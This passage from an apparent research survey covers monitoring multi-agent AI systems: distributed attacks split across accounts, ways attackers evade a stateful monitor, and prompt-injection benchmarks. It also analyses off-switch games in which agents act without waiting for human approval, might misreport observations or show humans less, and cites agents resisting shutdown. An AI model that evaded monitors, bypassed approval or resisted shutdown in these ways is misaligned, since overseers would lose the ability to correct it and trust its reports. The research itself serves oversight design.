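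The file-transfer example is less extreme because Agent A's trace contains evidence, though it never proves that a transfer is harmful. A monitor that flags every private file catches all harmful transfers, with a false alarm rate of 9/99, or about 9%.

If the combined record of the purchase preserves the order of events, it shows the fault immediately, because the payment comes before the approval. Someone who opens the two logs the next day finds one approval and one payment, but can't tell which came first unless the logs have times from a common clock or a shared sequence number. A monitor that receives every event as it happens can also see the order, provided that neither feed lags behind the other.

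A clock at only one site usually doesn't help. Bollig's observers count steps, including those at which they see nothing happen. If every purchase began at a known moment and took exactly two steps, site 1 could therefore tell whether its approval came first or second. But in an office where purchases can start at any time, site 1 learns nothing about the payment from the time of its approval.

The combined record must also show which events belong together. Suppose it lists "approval, payment, approval, payment". This is fine if the first pair belongs to order 7 and the second to order 8. But the company could also have approved order 7, paid for order 8, approved order 8 and then paid for order 7, which means it paid for order 8 before approving it. Without order numbers, the monitor can't tell these two cases apart.

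The company could also redesign the process so that site 1 sends an approval number to the payment agent, which must record it with the payment. Site 2's log would then show any payment without a number. As long as the number is genuine, this peer channel makes the fault codiagnosable by putting the missing evidence in that log.

### What no program can decide in general

Before building a monitor, a designer wants to know whether the available logs will be enough. Suppose the monitor receives every site's complete log but no record of how events at different sites interleaved. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) calls a system's good behaviour jointly observable if such logs always suffice to distinguish good runs from bad ones. The late approval example fails this test because its logs match those of a proper purchase.

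Tripakis and Rudie give an abstract example that also fits approvals and payments. A correct run consists of any number of approvals, each followed by its payment, and a bad run adds further payments at the end. Suppose site 1 sees only approvals and site 2 sees only payments. After one approval and two payments, site 1's observations are consistent with one proper purchase and site 2's with two. Neither site can detect the extra payment, but a monitor that receives only the two totals can. The information that sites must send to the monitor therefore depends on the fault, since detecting extra payments requires a count from each site, while detecting a late approval requires the order of events.

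Tripakis proved that joint observability is decidable for one observer but undecidable for two or more. No single program can therefore determine in advance, for every finite-state system with two separate logs, whether the logs will be enough. Monitors that read separate logs can still work, and a designer may still be able to settle the question for a particular system, as in the table of logs for approval and payment.

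Shorter messages don't make the general question easier. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) considers two sites that each send a single bit, calculated from everything the site has seen so far. A central program outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. No program can decide in general whether the sites can choose their bits so that the output is always right. Yin shows that such a program could also solve the Thue word problem, the problem of determining whether a set of replacement rules can turn one string of symbols into another. No program can solve that problem in general.

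Yin attributes the difficulty to the combined effect of separate observations and the rule for combining the bits. The question becomes decidable if the central program raises an alarm whenever either bit is 1, or if it does so only when both are. The file-transfer example needs only the "both" rule. A sends 1 for a private file, B sends 1 for a public destination, and the monitor blocks the transfer if it receives two 1s.

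Designers can also avoid the problem by merging the logs in order as the system writes them, which reduces the question to ordinary diagnosability with one observer. A program can check that in polynomial time. Requiring codiagnosability also keeps the question decidable. Qiu and Kumar's test takes time polynomial in the size of the system, although Cassez proved the general problem PSPACE-complete, and Yin notes that similar tests in control theory become hard as the number of agents grows. If the sites exchange messages that may take arbitrarily long to arrive, the question is undecidable again, as Sengupta and Tripakis (2002) proved in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable*. A common clock or sequence number, which is easy to add to a log, thus gives the monitor the order of events and makes the designer's question decidable.

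All these tests require a finite model of the system, which nobody has for language-model agents doing office work. For such agents, the definitions help a designer think through one specific fault at a time. Experiments are needed to measure how much a combined view helps in general.

### A monitor that remembers other sessions

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who spread one harmful task over several user accounts. A standard monitor, a language model that judges one trace at a time, caught almost every attack that stayed within one trace. At a modest false alarm rate, it caught only about 20% of the attacks spread over several traces. The paper also describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic uncovered a misuse campaign against about thirty targets by connecting evidence from separate agent sessions, but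 only afterwards. Brown and colleagues wanted a monitor that makes such connections while the agents are still working.

Reading every trace together with every other is far too slow for a platform with many thousands of users. Their stateful monitor, meaning one that keeps a memory between sessions, narrows the search in several steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based on that session alone.
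2. Another program turns the session's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares this with the centres of existing clusters of sessions and either adds the session to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.
3. Each cluster keeps its suspicious sessions, sorted by score and without duplicates.
4. If the new request has a high score, or if several moderately suspicious sessions have accumulated in its cluster, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious related sessions and decides whether to allow it.

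The memory works across accounts, so several weak signals can together trigger a review that none would trigger alone. Only a small share of requests reach the last step, and the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues mixed traces from 50 distributed attack tasks into ordinary traffic from coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated this five times with fresh samples of harmless traffic. The baseline was a standard monitor with the same language model (gpt-4.1-mini) and instructions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests. The false alarm rate was the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

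| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ranges come from running the stateful monitor with different thresholds. At 100 to 1, it either caught about 11 percentage points more attacks for the same false alarms or halved the false alarms for the same catch rate. It also intervened earlier. In the slowest cases, harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4.

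Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table shows that detection becomes harder. In the 10 to 1 row, the stateful monitor caught up to 87.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 3.09%. In the 100 to 1 row, with ten times as much harmless traffic, it needed a false alarm rate of 4.30% to catch 85%. Because the false alarm rates differ between the rows, the table doesn't directly show the advantage narrowing.

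More harmless traffic also lowers precision. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1.47% would refuse about 400 harmless conversations. Even if it also refused all 272 harmful ones, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. With a false alarm rate of 4.30%, only about 19% would be. A real platform may well carry far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

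The standard monitor's results show that these attacks resemble the file-transfer example more than late approval. Its catch rate of 55% at a false alarm rate of 1.47% is far above chance, so the individual traces did contain evidence, and the stateful monitor's gain came from adding it up. The language model in both monitors dates from April 2025, and a newer one might find more evidence in a single trace. One supervising agent knew the whole task, but the monitor could read only the traces of the agents that the supervisor directed. A platform that also recorded the supervisor could have found the harmful goal in that one trace. Recording an agent that knows the whole task can be more useful than combining the traces of many others, if the overseer has access to that agent.

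Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related sessions could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous sessions stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues compared each request with a group of related clusters and cleared duplicates. They acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

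### Steps that are harmful only together

The same difficulty arises within a single agent's trace. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, consider a series of requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that together accomplish a harmful goal $h$, although no single request does:

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h, \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A harmful goal split across several requests resembles a fault that is jointly diagnosable but not codiagnosable, meaning that it can be detected by combining observations from several sites but not by any site alone. Here, the requests correspond to the sites. A filter that checks each request separately will either miss such a goal or refuse many harmless requests. Pramod and colleagues therefore evaluate monitors on whole traces, and check both whether and when a monitor raises an alarm.

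Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces. Some contain requests of this kind, and others contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a tool's output that diverts the agent from its task. Harmless traces serve as controls. The harm window starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one trace the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the harm was complete.

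Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful trace a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on divided goals and 0.99 on prompt injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation fell to 0.52 on prompt injection. The monitors differed in what they judged, so these figures don't isolate the value of seeing more of the trace.

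When the goal was divided, all the monitors, including those with a high AUC, were poor at raising the alarm inside the harm window. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer can intervene in time. The traces are partly artificial, because a language model wrote the agents' replies and, for the divided goals, also simulated the tools. The main results also concern one central agent, so they support viewing several steps together more directly than viewing several agents together.

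### Why a wider view can still fail

Giving a monitor more material doesn't ensure that it notices the relevant parts. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just received more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it. They also cite a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they see less. One configuration in the benchmark builds on this finding by having one model quote the relevant passages and another score only the quotes.

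Brown and colleagues found a similar limit. Their monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but within a single conversation the flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and then levelled off. So combining records seems to help most when something selects the few that are related.

Their monitor selected material by similarity of meaning. This is useful when accounts have no visible connection, but it is a poor substitute for a common identifier. An approval that mentions "the Henderson order" and a payment to "supplier 4471" may concern the same purchase without resembling each other, while two payments to different suppliers may look nearly identical. Inside one company, the platform can assign each task a number and attach it to every message and tool call that the task causes,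 but separate companies would first have to agree on the numbers.

Reasoning that passes through several agents is harder to reconstruct. Suppose one agent reads a contract and reports that the supplier has standing approval. A second agent shortens this to "cleared", and a third makes the payment. The contract covered a different branch of the supplier, but the third agent's trace contains only the word "cleared", and each handoff looks reasonable. To find the error, a monitor has to follow the claim back to the contract. Even with every agent's trace, it can do this only if the traces show which message each conclusion rests on. Reid and colleagues' proposal to log what each agent inferred from a message would help with this. They also warn that communication between agents can become unreadable to humans, and in that case even a complete record may not reveal the reasoning.

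Often nobody has the complete record, because each tool and agent sends its telemetry (the data a running system reports about itself) to a different place. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case in which one agent's view shows three tools and another's shows four, but no screen shows the combined chain of eleven. A person could therefore approve each agent's part without ever seeing the whole chain. Nguyen and colleagues compiled their list of threats with help from generative AI and had an expert review it, so the case illustrates a plausible problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

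Within one organisation, engineers can fix this by sending all telemetry to one store with common identifiers and a common clock. This is harder when agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can order every agent's operator to hand over its logs only in the first kind. If the company that approves purchases and the bank that pays for them keep separate records, a monitor at either one has access only to that site's log. It can detect a late approval only if the company and the bank agree to share times and order numbers.

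## Does sharing information make an AI agent defer to humans more?

An overseer who detects a problem in time can prevent it only if the agent stops when told to or asks before acting. A shield can force an agent to stop, but only in situations its designers wrote a rule for. Where there is no rule, it matters whether the agent has any reason to ask. Researchers study this with a simple model called the off-switch game.

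### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could do something on a human's behalf. The action is worth an amount $U$ to the human, which may be negative, and the robot's only goal is to earn the human as much as possible. The human knows $U$. The robot has only a probability for each value it might take. It has three moves:

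- act at once and bypass the off switch, which pays $U$;
- switch itself off, which pays 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, which pays $U$, or switches the robot off, which pays 0.

The third move is deferral. A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is never worse than the better of the other two moves:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

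Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action's value $U$ is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 and switching off has a value of 0, but waiting has an expected value of 6 because the human knows $U$ and will stop the action if it is negative. If the robot were already certain of $U$, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model an error-prone human who allows the action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more random choices. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact limit for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance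 $\sigma^2$. It prefers to wait, or is indifferent, if and only if

$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

A robot will defer to a rather unreliable human if it is uncertain, but not if it is confident. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows that sharing evidence with each other can make agents less inclined to defer. Suppose two agents have independent evidence of equal quality about the same action, and each estimates its value at 0.4 with a variance of 1. Suppose also that $\beta$, which is lower when the human's choices are more reliable, is 1. An agent then acts without asking only if its estimate is above a limit of 0.5, so either agent alone would wait. If they pool their evidence, the estimate stays at 0.4 but the variance halves, which lowers the limit to 0.25, so an agent would now act without asking. If they also sent the evidence to the human, and it made the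 human's choices reliable enough to bring $\beta$ below about 0.6, they would wait again.

### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The state of the world is random, and the human and the AI assistant each receive their own observation of it. The assistant has the same three moves as before, and if it waits, the human decides based on their own observation. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest average payoff.

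The main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants to delete some files and runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Another agent supplies the code, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. Only the human sees the version, and only the assistant sees the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

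| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing damage.

If the assistant always waits and sends no messages, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code yields −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it yields +2 on average, so the human approves. Both decisions are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 2.0. An assistant that sees legacy code therefore does better by running it without asking, which yields +1 on average, than by asking, which yields −½ on average.

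| Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No messages; the assistant always waits | (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 |
| No messages; it runs legacy code at once and asks about modern code | (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 |
| It tells the human which code it has and always waits | (3 + 5)/4 = 2 |

Garber and colleagues show that, without messages, only the second policy is optimal. The third row follows from the same payoffs. Once the human knows both facts, they can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, so the assistant no longer has a reason to act alone.

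The second policy earns the human more than constant deferral does, but Garber and colleagues still worry about it because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what the human cares about. An assistant that acts alone to maximise an incomplete payoff also removes the human's chance to object.

### Who should report to whom

The payoff is 2 whichever side does the reporting. Suppose the human tells the assistant the version, and the assistant sends nothing back. The assistant can run the code in the two good cases and switch itself off in the two bad ones. It could also ask for approval before running good code, but the human, who still can't see the code, would have no information to add and could approve every request.

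Garber and colleagues prove this in general. If the assistant can send enough different messages to report its whole observation, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits. If the human can instead report their whole observation, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. In both cases the side that receives the full report can decide alone, even if the two observations together don't reveal the whole state.

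When a human and an AI agent share all their information with each other, the payoff is the same whichever of them decides, so a designer who wants human control has to choose it for other reasons. A company that gives its agents access to what its staff know, through shared documents or email, gives the agents more reason to act alone unless a monitor channel also sends the agents' observations to the staff in time for their decisions.

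### How better information can reduce deferral

As with Pynadath and Tambe's teams, neither more information nor a wider channel ever lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. But Garber and colleagues give several counterexamples showing that these changes don't always increase deferral, even though full reporting by the assistant allows it to defer all the time.

The first gives the human more information. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, P and Q, and all six combinations are equally likely.

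| | Type P | Type Q |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. Running the code on a version that begins with 1 loses on average, whichever type the code is, so the human refuses on those versions and approves on version 2.0. The assistant does best by always waiting, and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

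Now the human sees the full version number. The human still refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −2, but approves on version 1.1, where it is +½. Both decisions are right for type Q but wrong for type P, where the human turns down a gain of 1 and accepts a loss of 2. So the assistant runs type P without asking and asks only about type Q, which raises the payoff to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. If a rule forced the assistant to ask every time, the payoff would be 7/6, which is 1/6 lower but still better than before.

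Garber and colleagues explain the effect by looking at the combinations in which the players can get the code to run. If only the first digit of the version number is shared, no pair of policies runs the code in every case except the one where running it loses 5. Sharing the full number makes this possible, but only if the assistant stops asking about type P. New information gives the players new options, and the best option may involve either more waiting or less.

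Here too, the assistant defers again if it reports everything it knows. If it tells a human who sees the full version number which type of code it has, the human can run only the four profitable combinations. The payoff is then 10/6, or 5/3, and the assistant must wait every time to reach it. The same report wouldn't help a human who sees only the first digit, because that human's best decisions don't depend on the type. The value of a monitor channel therefore depends partly on what the overseer already knows.

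In the second counterexample, the assistant sees less. It offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, but its fixes sometimes add new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Only the programmer knows their own skill, and only the assistant sees the bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many, because fixing many bugs helps programmers of every skill level. The two then make no mistakes, and their payoff is 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few and otherwise acts alone, because fixing the bugs in those cases helps even experts on average. The payoff drops to 5/3. So withholding information from an agent to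 make it ask more often can have the opposite effect.

Allowing slightly more communication between the assistant and the human can also make the assistant defer less. The next table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. The assistant sees X, Y or Z, and the human sees one of four situations. The payoffs are rescaled so that all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
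| Situation 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Situation 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The best policy depends on how many different messages the assistant can send:

- With no channel, it always waits. The human approves only in situation 4, and the payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.
- With two possible messages, it waits on X and Y, uses the messages to distinguish them, and acts alone on Z. The payoff is 39.5/12, about 3.29.
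- With three possible messages, it reports everything and always waits. The payoff is 41.5/12, about 3.46.

Two messages can't distinguish three observations. Confusing X with Y risks a large loss, while acting on Z without asking risks a loss of only 1, so the assistant uses its messages to tell X from Y and acts on Z without asking. If it had to wait every time, the best it could do with two messages is 39/12, or 3.25. The table uses +1.5 where the published example has +1. With +1, a policy that always waits does equally well with two messages, so the published example shows only that waiting less can be one of the best policies. Changing the number to +1.5 makes waiting less the only best policy.

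A monitor channel that carries only a label or a one-line summary resembles the middle case. The payoff is higher than with no channel, but the agent may defer to the human less often. Garber and colleagues also show that further limiting what the human can tell the agent can reduce deferral.

One might suspect that all this depends on a very sophisticated human. In an optimal pair of policies, the decision to wait is itself a message. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who draws no such inferences. The first two counterexamples work without any change, and a new problem appears. With this simpler human, giving the human more information can lower the payoff:

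| | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Case 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Case 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who can distinguish all three cases approves only case 1, because case 2 loses on average, so the payoff is 1/3. A human who can tell only whether it is case 3 approves both case 1 and case 2. In case 2, the assistant then asks about the first type and switches itself off for the second, which avoids the loss of 3 and raises the payoff to 1/2. An assistant that could choose what the human sees would therefore choose to show less, even though it shares the human's payoff. This is a reason to have the platform record observations instead of relying on the agent to select them.

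Garber and colleagues chose the payoffs in these examples to show that more information can reduce deferral. The examples don't establish that it usually does, and the paper leaves open whether such cases are common in real systems.

### When another agent may act first

With several assistants instead of one, an agent that would otherwise wait for a human may act because it expects another agent not to wait. Agrawal and colleagues study this with two agents that choose at the same time. They call an agent corrigible if it prefers waiting for human approval to acting directly or switching off.

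In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

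If the second system is off, the first earns 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it would defer. When both are running, there are two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither system can gain by changing only its own move. In one, both wait while the governments coordinate, and each earns 6. In the other, both act and each earns 3. Both systems are better off in the first equilibrium, but a system that expects the other to act earns more by acting too.

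The model contains no messages, so this paragraph extends it. Let $q$ be the probability that the other system waits. Acting gives an expected payoff of $3 + q$ and waiting gives $2 + 4q$, so waiting is better when $q$ exceeds one third. If a system can reliably see that the other is waiting, then $q = 1$, and it gets 6 by waiting but only 4 by acting. If one system moves first and the other can see its move, the first should wait, because the other will then wait too. Here a peer channel increases deferral to humans by removing the uncertainty about whether the other system will wait, which is what leads each system to act.

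A promise to wait is weaker evidence than an observation, because a system that intends to act would make the same promise. It gets 4 if the other system waits and only 3 otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues similarly say that communication could help agents coordinate on waiting but would need a design that prevents misrepresentation. A shared record of which systems have actually paused for approval would work better than exchanging promises.

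An agent may act without asking even when it sees the other agent wait. The published version of the paper replaces the crisis with two advertising campaigns under one marketing manager. If both run, the firm splits its budget between them 40/60. Each agent estimates its own campaign at +0.48 and the other's at −0.48, with a variance of 1, and the manager sometimes chooses wrongly ($\beta = 1$). Each estimate is just inside the limit of 0.5, so each agent alone would ask the manager. When both agents are involved, the only equilibrium in which neither picks its move at random is for both to launch without asking. Agrawal and colleagues explain that an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do harm.

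In this game, the first agent expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, even when the second agent waits, so knowing the second agent's move would not make the first defer. The agents disagree about what the campaigns are worth, so they need to share the evidence behind their estimates. If sharing it led both to value each campaign at 0 on average, then under the paper's formulas waiting would be the best move for each agent, whatever the other did. This calculation is also not in the paper, and real evidence might lead the agents to estimates that make acting more attractive.

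Designers can also remove the conflict without any exchange of information. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each defer alone also defer together, however many there are. Giving the two campaigns separate budgets might meet this condition. However, even a small bonus for acting together can stop agents from deferring. An agent that values its own action at 0.4 would wait, but if acting together adds 0.15, its action contributes 0.55 when the other agent acts, so it prefers to act too.

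### What the games leave out

All the results about the File Deletion Game assume shared payoffs, a rational human, free questions and a single round. The assumption of a rational human is easy to test on the game's payoff table. Suppose the assistant reports the code correctly but the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in every case. The assistant earns $2 - 3.5e$ on average if it always waits for the human, and $1.75 - 2.5e$ if it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code right away. It should therefore stop asking about legacy code once the human is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Full information supports deferral only if the human uses it well, and a reviewer who approves by reflex may not do so.

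Questions also take up human attention. If each question lowers the payoff by more than ½, running legacy code without asking is again the better policy, even with a full report. Garber and colleagues cite a result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusion of the original off-switch game also depends on feedback carrying no penalty.

The assumption of shared payoffs matters more than the others. An assistant with a goal of its own might report modern code as legacy code to get an approval, and no theorem about the size of the channel would rule this out. Even with a shared goal, an assistant can have a new reason not to defer when the game has more than one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, consult that source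 and then decide for itself. In a multi-agent system, another agent could be such a source.

The games also describe the best possible policies, which trained agents may not find. An agent can fail to defer for reasons unrelated to what it or the human knows. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it.

### Making deference a goal of its own

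In the games so far, an agent defers only when deferring earns more. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to reward deference directly. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, $\alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$, in order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch working;
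3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. low impact, which penalises actions that change what the agent could still achieve for a range of other goals;
5. the ordinary task, whose payoff can't exceed some bound $B$ in size.

The weights have to be far enough apart that a lower score can never outweigh a higher one. For deference, the condition is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

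The agent loses $2\alpha_1$ if it acts alone instead of waiting. It can gain at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, which is less than it loses. So it waits whenever it can, regardless of what it or the human knows. Nayebi presents this as a reply to Garber and colleagues, because giving the human more information or the agent less can no longer reduce deferral.

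The reply works by rewarding the agent for waiting, which lowers its task payoff in the File Deletion Game. Without messages, Nayebi's agent asks about legacy code too and earns 1 on the task, whereas an agent that may act alone earns 7/4. With a full report, either agent earns 2. The report thus adds 1 to the payoff of an agent that must always defer, but only 1/4 to that of one that may act alone. Designers who bind an agent more firmly to human decisions therefore need to keep the human better informed.

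The truthfulness score penalises false statements but not silence, so it doesn't guarantee that the human will learn what the agent has observed. In the File Deletion Game, the task score gives the agent a reason to report the code. But when the task score leaves out something the human cares about, none of the five scores requires the agent to mention it, and the human would have to learn it from a record kept by the platform.

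Nayebi also proves that an agent can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good on average. To guarantee a net benefit, he assumes that switching off is harmless on average and that the human always refuses when their observation and the agent's message imply that refusing is better in expectation. Such a human can still approve a harmful transfer if nobody has told them the destination is public.

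Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and start agents of their own, even if they learn the five scores and plan imperfectly. The probability of a safety violation then stays below a bound that depends on the size of the learning and planning errors. A small bound requires accurate scores in the situations the agent will meet, and Nayebi describes achieving this as the remaining challenge, a problem of data coverage and generalisation. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no program can decide in general whether such an agent will ever stop deferring, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

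## Do agents that share information correct one another's errors or copy them?

An agent with its own evidence can notice that a peer's message is wrong, but it can also trust the message and give up a correct view. In the file-transfer example, suppose a third agent, C, also reads each file and judges whether it holds private data. Suppose too that A and C are each right 90% of the time, whatever the file, and that their errors are independent. They are then both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, and they disagree in the other 18%. If a human settles every disagreement correctly, only 1% of the final judgements are wrong.

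Now suppose A sends C its conclusion, and C repeats it. The two never disagree, and 10% of the judgements are wrong. C may even have noticed the salary figures in a file but disregarded them because A's message called the file harmless.

Agreement between agents is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views separately. An overseer who receives only the verdicts could easily prefer the arrangement in which the agents always agree, even though two agents that read the same faulty summary would agree just as reliably. To check whether the agents reached their views separately, the overseer needs a record of what each one had read before it answered.

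### Restarting a conversation that has gone wrong

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested a monitor on a detective game in which no agent has all the clues. In one version, an agent called the Accuser knows what the culprit looks like, and another called Intel knows what each of ten suspects looks like. The Accuser can ask questions or end the game by accusing someone. In the other version, every agent knows all the suspects but has different facts about the culprit, and any agent can make the accusation. A single confused agent can therefore lose the game for the team. Barbi and colleagues call such an agent "rogue", without implying bad intent.

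The monitor works as follows:

1. Whenever an agent names a suspect, the monitor reads the probabilities that the language model gave to the likeliest next words.
2. It calculates how uncertain the model was. One measure is the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly torn between two suspects.
3. A classifier trained on finished games uses such measures, and in some versions the turn number, to estimate the probability that the team will win.
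4. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the game restarts with an empty conversation.

With one restart allowed, the share of games won in the Accuser version rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. The gains in the other version were 4.1, 4.5 and 7.0 points. A second restart raised the average gain in the Accuser version from 9.0 to 11.8 points but did not raise it in the other version.

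Barbi and colleagues also used GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from a shared stock and discuss their plans after each catch. A catch can't be undone, so the monitor could only restart the latest discussion. With the monitor, teams running Qwen-1.5-110B kept the stock alive for all twelve rounds in 55% of games, compared with 35% without it. This difference could be chance, because there were only 20 games and the margins of error were about 20 points either way. GPT-4o teams always kept the stock alive, and the monitor raised their efficiency score from 69.1% to 76.0%.

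The table shows what happened in the Accuser version when the researchers changed parts of the method, using Qwen-2.5-72B.

| Method | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Best monitor, one restart | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Best monitor, up to two restarts | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Second-best monitor | 69.3% | 34.0 |
| Worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Reset only the agent that set off the alarm | 56.6% | 20.1 |

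The worst monitor used almost as many turns as the best monitor with a single restart but gained only about 2 points, so extra turns don't explain the improvement. Resetting one agent did not help, probably because the false statement stayed in the conversation, where both agents could still rely on it. In a sample of 50 alarms, 48% followed a false statement that one agent had shared with the other, and 28% followed other recognisable faults, such as asking repeatedly about the same suspect. Barbi and colleagues found no clear fault behind the remaining 24%.

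This monitor has no evidence about the agent at fault. It can detect that an agent is unsure, but it has little basis for flagging one that is confidently wrong. It also has the team try again without telling the agents what was wrong, which helps only if the team sometimes succeeds.

### Several agents that could each prevent the harm

Designers can also divide decisions so that more than one agent is able to prevent any harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies this for agents that act in turn. It calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A decision process has peer $k$-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least $k$ responsible agents.

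In the main example, three factories must each dump one load of pollutant. Factory F1 can use lake A or B, F2 can use B or C, and F3 can use A or C. They act in that order. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish, and dead fish in any lake count as harm.

| F1 | F2 | F3 | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | Fish survive | – |
| A | B | A | Fish die | F3 |
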